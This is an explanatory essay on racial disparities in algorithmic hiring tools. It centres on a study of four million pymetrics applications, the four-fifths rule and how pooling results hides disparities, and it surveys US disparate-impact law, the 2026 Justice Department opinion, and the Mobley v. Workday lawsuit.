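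Anyone building a credit model faces this conflict, because a lender can't discover a racial gap without using recorded or estimated race, and can't deliberately narrow it without considering race when choosing a model. Defenders of the state rule can reply that the chosen model may still ignore race when it assesses each applicant, so two people with the same file get the same answer. Whether that is enough depends on whether the legal requirement of equal treatment covers the model's design as well as its decisions.

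## Four million applications screened by one hiring vendor

Like most credit models, a hiring tool can work without receiving an applicant's race. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied one such tool used by large employers, with records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information before publication but could not veto their findings.

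### From games to recommendations

Each applicant plays 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, planning, trust, altruism and willingness to take risks. To build a classifier for a client, pymetrics collects gameplay from at least 50 of the client's employees who already do the job, and trains the classifier to tell them apart from random people in its database. A high score therefore means the applicant plays like these employees. Whether it also means she would do the job well depends partly on which employees the client chose.

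The classifier gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1 and recommends those above 0.5. On average, it doesn't recommend 41.8% of applications. Employers probably reject most of these unread, because each position attracts about 2,400 applications. The records don't show whom the employers interviewed or hired, so the results cover only recommendations.

### The four-fifths rule

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, uses a rule of thumb to decide which disparities deserve scrutiny. An investigator divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the result, called the impact ratio, is below four-fifths, the procedure may have an adverse impact on the group with the lower rate.

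Suppose a tool recommends 60 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold, so the tool fails. If it had recommended 48 Black applicants, the ratio would have been 0.8 and the tool would have passed.

Small numbers can produce a low ratio by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues also required the gap to be statistically significant. For selection rates s₁ and s₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, they calculated

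z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p is the selection rate for the two groups combined. A gap counts if z is at least 1.96. In the example z is 2.12, so the result stands. With 12 of 20 white applicants and 9 of 20 Black applicants, the impact ratio is still 0.75 but z is only 0.95, and the gap could easily be luck.

### What pooling hid

Pymetrics had published an analysis that combined all its recommendations and found no ratio below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled their data. The tool recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers then tested each position separately, as the EEOC's guidelines do, and corrected for the large number of tests.

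| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions showing adverse impact | Share of group's applications sent to them | Share of group's applicants who applied to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 | 25.9% | 30.7% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, reports that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants applied to positions with adverse impact. In the paper, those figures are shares of applications, and the shares of applicants are higher, at 31% and 19%.

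Only some of the applicants to these positions lost a recommendation because of the disparity. If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most recommended group for these positions, it would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants. Dividing each number by that group's applications to these positions gives an average gap of about 29 percentage points for Black applicants and 25 for Asian applicants, far larger than the pooled gaps.

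Pooling can hide disparities that run in opposite directions. Stanford HAI gives the example of a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With 100 applicants from each group for each job, the numbers might be as follows.

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75, against white applicants |
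| Finance | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67, against Black applicants |
| Both | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, but the tool passes when an auditor pools their results. A Black applicant for the finance job does not benefit when the tool favors Black applicants for the warehouse job.

Disparities probably rarely cancelled out exactly in this way at pymetrics, since only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants. More likely, they were diluted by positions with little or no disparity. If a tool recommends 60% of both Black and white applicants for nine of ten equally popular jobs, but 30% of Black and 60% of white applicants for the tenth, the pooled ratio of Black to white recommendation rates is 0.95. Even grouping positions by occupation hid nearly all the disparities.

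Some of the 82 results could be false alarms. The method picks the most recommended group for comparison after seeing the data, which favours groups whose rates are high by luck, and the correction for multiple tests doesn't address this. But Hispanic applicants sent about as many applications as Black applicants and would have faced the same problem. Only six positions showed adverse impact against them, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the results for Black applicants.

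Missing data are a bigger concern. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and the researchers could test a position for a group only if enough applicants from that group did. They therefore expect that they undercounted adverse impact. They probably did undercount the positions with adverse impact, but the gaps themselves could be larger or smaller than they appear if applicants who reported their race played differently from those who didn't. Applicants also came from many countries, and London was the most common city, so US law wouldn't apply to every position.

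### What a paired test would have found

Pymetrics collects race in a questionnaire that employers can choose to include, but the classifier uses only gameplay data. Changing an applicant's answer from Black to white would therefore not change her score, even for the 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants.

The résumé experiments got around this problem by changing names, but the classifier doesn't read names either. A tester also can't easily invent gameplay that signals race and is otherwise identical, because nobody knows which movements in a game would signal race. Testing counterfactual fairness would need a causal model of how race affects performance in each game.

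A group test doesn't need such a model, but it can't show whether a Black applicant with a score of 0.4 would have been recommended had she been white. She wants to know what caused the decision in her case, while the regulator wants to know whether the procedure excludes many people like her without a good reason.

### Proxies or differences relevant to the job

The disparities could arise because gameplay acts as a proxy for race, because it measures abilities the job requires, or both. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations, because they had no independent measure of applicants' ability or of how well the classifiers predicted success.

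The training method gives reason to suspect that the models use proxies for protected attributes. Suppose 45 of the 50 employees a client picks as examples are white, and white people tend to play one game more cautiously for reasons unrelated to work. A classifier would learn to reward caution, even if cautious people were no better at the job. Pymetrics tries to prevent this by adjusting its models before use, and outside researchers it funded found that all seven models they inspected had been adjusted this way. The adjustment may fail if later applicants differ from the people in the data used to check it.

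The most useful evidence would come from people hired regardless of their scores. Suppose an employer hires a random sample of applicants and rates their work a year later. If, in every racial group, 70% of the recommended workers and 40% of the others do well, the score predicts job performance. If Black workers who were recommended do no better than those who weren't, the score doesn't predict performance for them. The employer would also need to check that its ratings were fair, since a biased manager could make a biased score look accurate.

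A researcher could also search the gameplay data for proxies for race, as auditors do with credit models. If removing the features that best predict race narrows the gap without making the classifier worse at predicting job performance, the employer has little reason to keep those features.

The records also don't establish that the tool made hiring less fair than it would otherwise have been. Stanford HAI writes that such tools "increase racial bias", but the researchers didn't observe how the same employers would have screened the same people without pymetrics. The experiments with matched résumés found that human recruiters also treat Black and white names differently.

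### Rejected by every employer

Because one vendor screened for many employers, Bommasani and colleagues could also check whether the same people were rejected everywhere they applied. Pymetrics stores an applicant's gameplay for 330 days and reuses it when she applies for another job. In 42 cases, different employers used the same classifier, so an applicant rejected by one was certain to be rejected by the other within the 330 days.

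Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had independently turned away 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, received no recommendation. That group is small, but at every number of applications, the researchers found more people rejected from every position they applied to than chance would produce. When they ran the same analysis on the replies to Kline and colleagues' invented applicants, such across-the-board rejections were about as common as independent decisions would produce.

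Real applicants may keep applying because earlier applications failed, which would exaggerate the pattern. A simulation avoided this problem by running 939 randomly chosen people through 495 classifiers. Everyone received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But when the researchers randomly drew classifiers for positions each person might plausibly have applied to, a person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the classifiers' decisions had been independent.

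An applicant who is rejected everywhere may be of any race. Each classifier could satisfy the Lipschitz condition and have an impact ratio of 1, and still reject her. Kathleen Creel, one of the researchers, says in *Fortune* that a dominant vendor's "quirks or shortfalls" can spread across a whole sector (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*). Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

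### What employment law requires

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids US employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Using a tool that subtracted points from Black applicants' scores would be disparate treatment, and a paired test could expose it. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly forbidden adjusting test scores by race, so an employer can't add points to Black applicants' scores to close a gap either.

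Disparate impact is the theory that fits the pymetrics results. A claim has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparity.

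Showing that a hiring tool fails the four-fifths rule helps an applicant only with the first step of a discrimination claim. An employer might defend a low ratio with a study showing that gameplay predicts job performance, and the applicant might reply with a retrained model that predicts equally well and has a smaller gap. Bommasani and colleagues lacked the evidence for either argument, and they note that adverse impact doesn't by itself make an employer's conduct illegal.

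New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex and race, but the law sets no ratio that a tool must achieve. The official example for auditors appears to merge a vendor's data from several employers, so the published figures for a tool like pymetrics could look reassuring despite disparities in particular positions. Bommasani and colleagues recommend auditing each position separately. They also cite research that found the law has had limited effect because employers have discretion over whether it covers them.

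The EU's AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Bommasani and colleagues say compliance duties begin on 2 August 2026, although in November 2025 the European Commission had proposed postponing them. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, but lets them choose the test. They could use a paired test, though neither the Act nor Local Law 144 requires one.

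### The Justice Department's opinion

On 9 June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. It argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid such results.

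Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was itself unlawful discrimination because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim. An employer that finds a racial gap in a hiring tool's results faces a similar risk if it drops the tool solely to change them.

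The office would keep disparate impact as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination, with three limits:

- An employer would need to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores would count as job-related unless an applicant proved otherwise.
- The applicant would have to prove that the specific practice, and not some outside factor, caused the disparity.
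- The applicant would also have to identify an alternative that works equally well, costs no more and produces less disparity.

These limits would greatly affect a case based on the pymetrics results. Under the EEOC's guidelines, an employer can defend a test with a study of how well it predicts performance, which has 34 "essential" requirements. Under the opinion, an employer might only need to argue that resembling successful employees is a sensible reason to recommend someone. The applicant would then have to find a better classifier, probably without access to the gameplay data or the code.

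In a guide to the opinion, the National Women's Law Center (2026) replies that only Congress and the courts can change the law. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs*, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. The center adds that a statistical gap alone doesn't make an employer liable under the existing test, because the employer can always defend a practice that the job requires. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues for applying the doctrine to AI in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She says civil rights law is one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated screening.

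The office has a point about incentives, as the New Haven case showed. Its third limit is harder to reconcile with the statute. In its opinion, the office describes Title VII as requiring the applicant to offer an alternative only after the employer has justified its practice, but concludes that an employer can't be liable at all without evidence of an alternative. Under the statute, an employer that can't justify a harmful practice should lose even if nobody has proposed a better one.

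Courts don't have to follow the opinion, which binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Workers can still sue employers themselves (Zheliabovskii, 2026, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*), but CBS News reported that those who rely on the EEOC will probably find it harder to win. The Justice Department told businesses they could use tests generally related to job performance without fear of violating Title VII merely because groups' results differ, but an employer that relies on this assurance could still lose a private lawsuit.

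The agency was also preparing to withdraw the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency had sent the proposal to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the official agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Withdrawal would remove the agency's guidance on how to validate a test but would not change Title VII.

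Employers must now decide whether to keep testing their tools for disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes this choice as more complicated since the opinion. Testing could produce evidence for a lawsuit, and changing a tool in response could prompt a claim from the group that had done better. Employers that don't test may not discover a disparity until applicants sue.

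### Mobley v. Workday

A California lawsuit will help decide whether applicants can also hold the vendor responsible. Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

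In 2024 the federal court dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed, on the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers using its software. In 2025 it allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

Workday later argued that California's civil rights laws didn't apply to the case. At a hearing, the judge called this argument "odd" because it seemed to expose the California-based company to the laws of every state and country instead (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). In June 2026 the court ruled that Workday must face the California claims (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*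 (Sellers, 2026) describes the decision as a refusal to dismiss, so Mobley still has to prove his case.

The Justice Department's opinion may have little effect on much of the case. It binds neither the court nor California, and the Office of Legal Counsel, which wrote it, expressly did not address age discrimination. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under the separate federal age discrimination law since 2005.

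More than 100 rejections don't by themselves show that age or race was the cause, since the software may have rejected most applicants for those jobs. Mobley's lawyers will need rejection rates for older and younger applicants, and the court may have to decide whether to compare them job by job or across all of Workday's customers. If the software reads résumés, an expert could also run a paired test by changing the graduation year on a rejected application, removing other clues to age, and running it through the software again.
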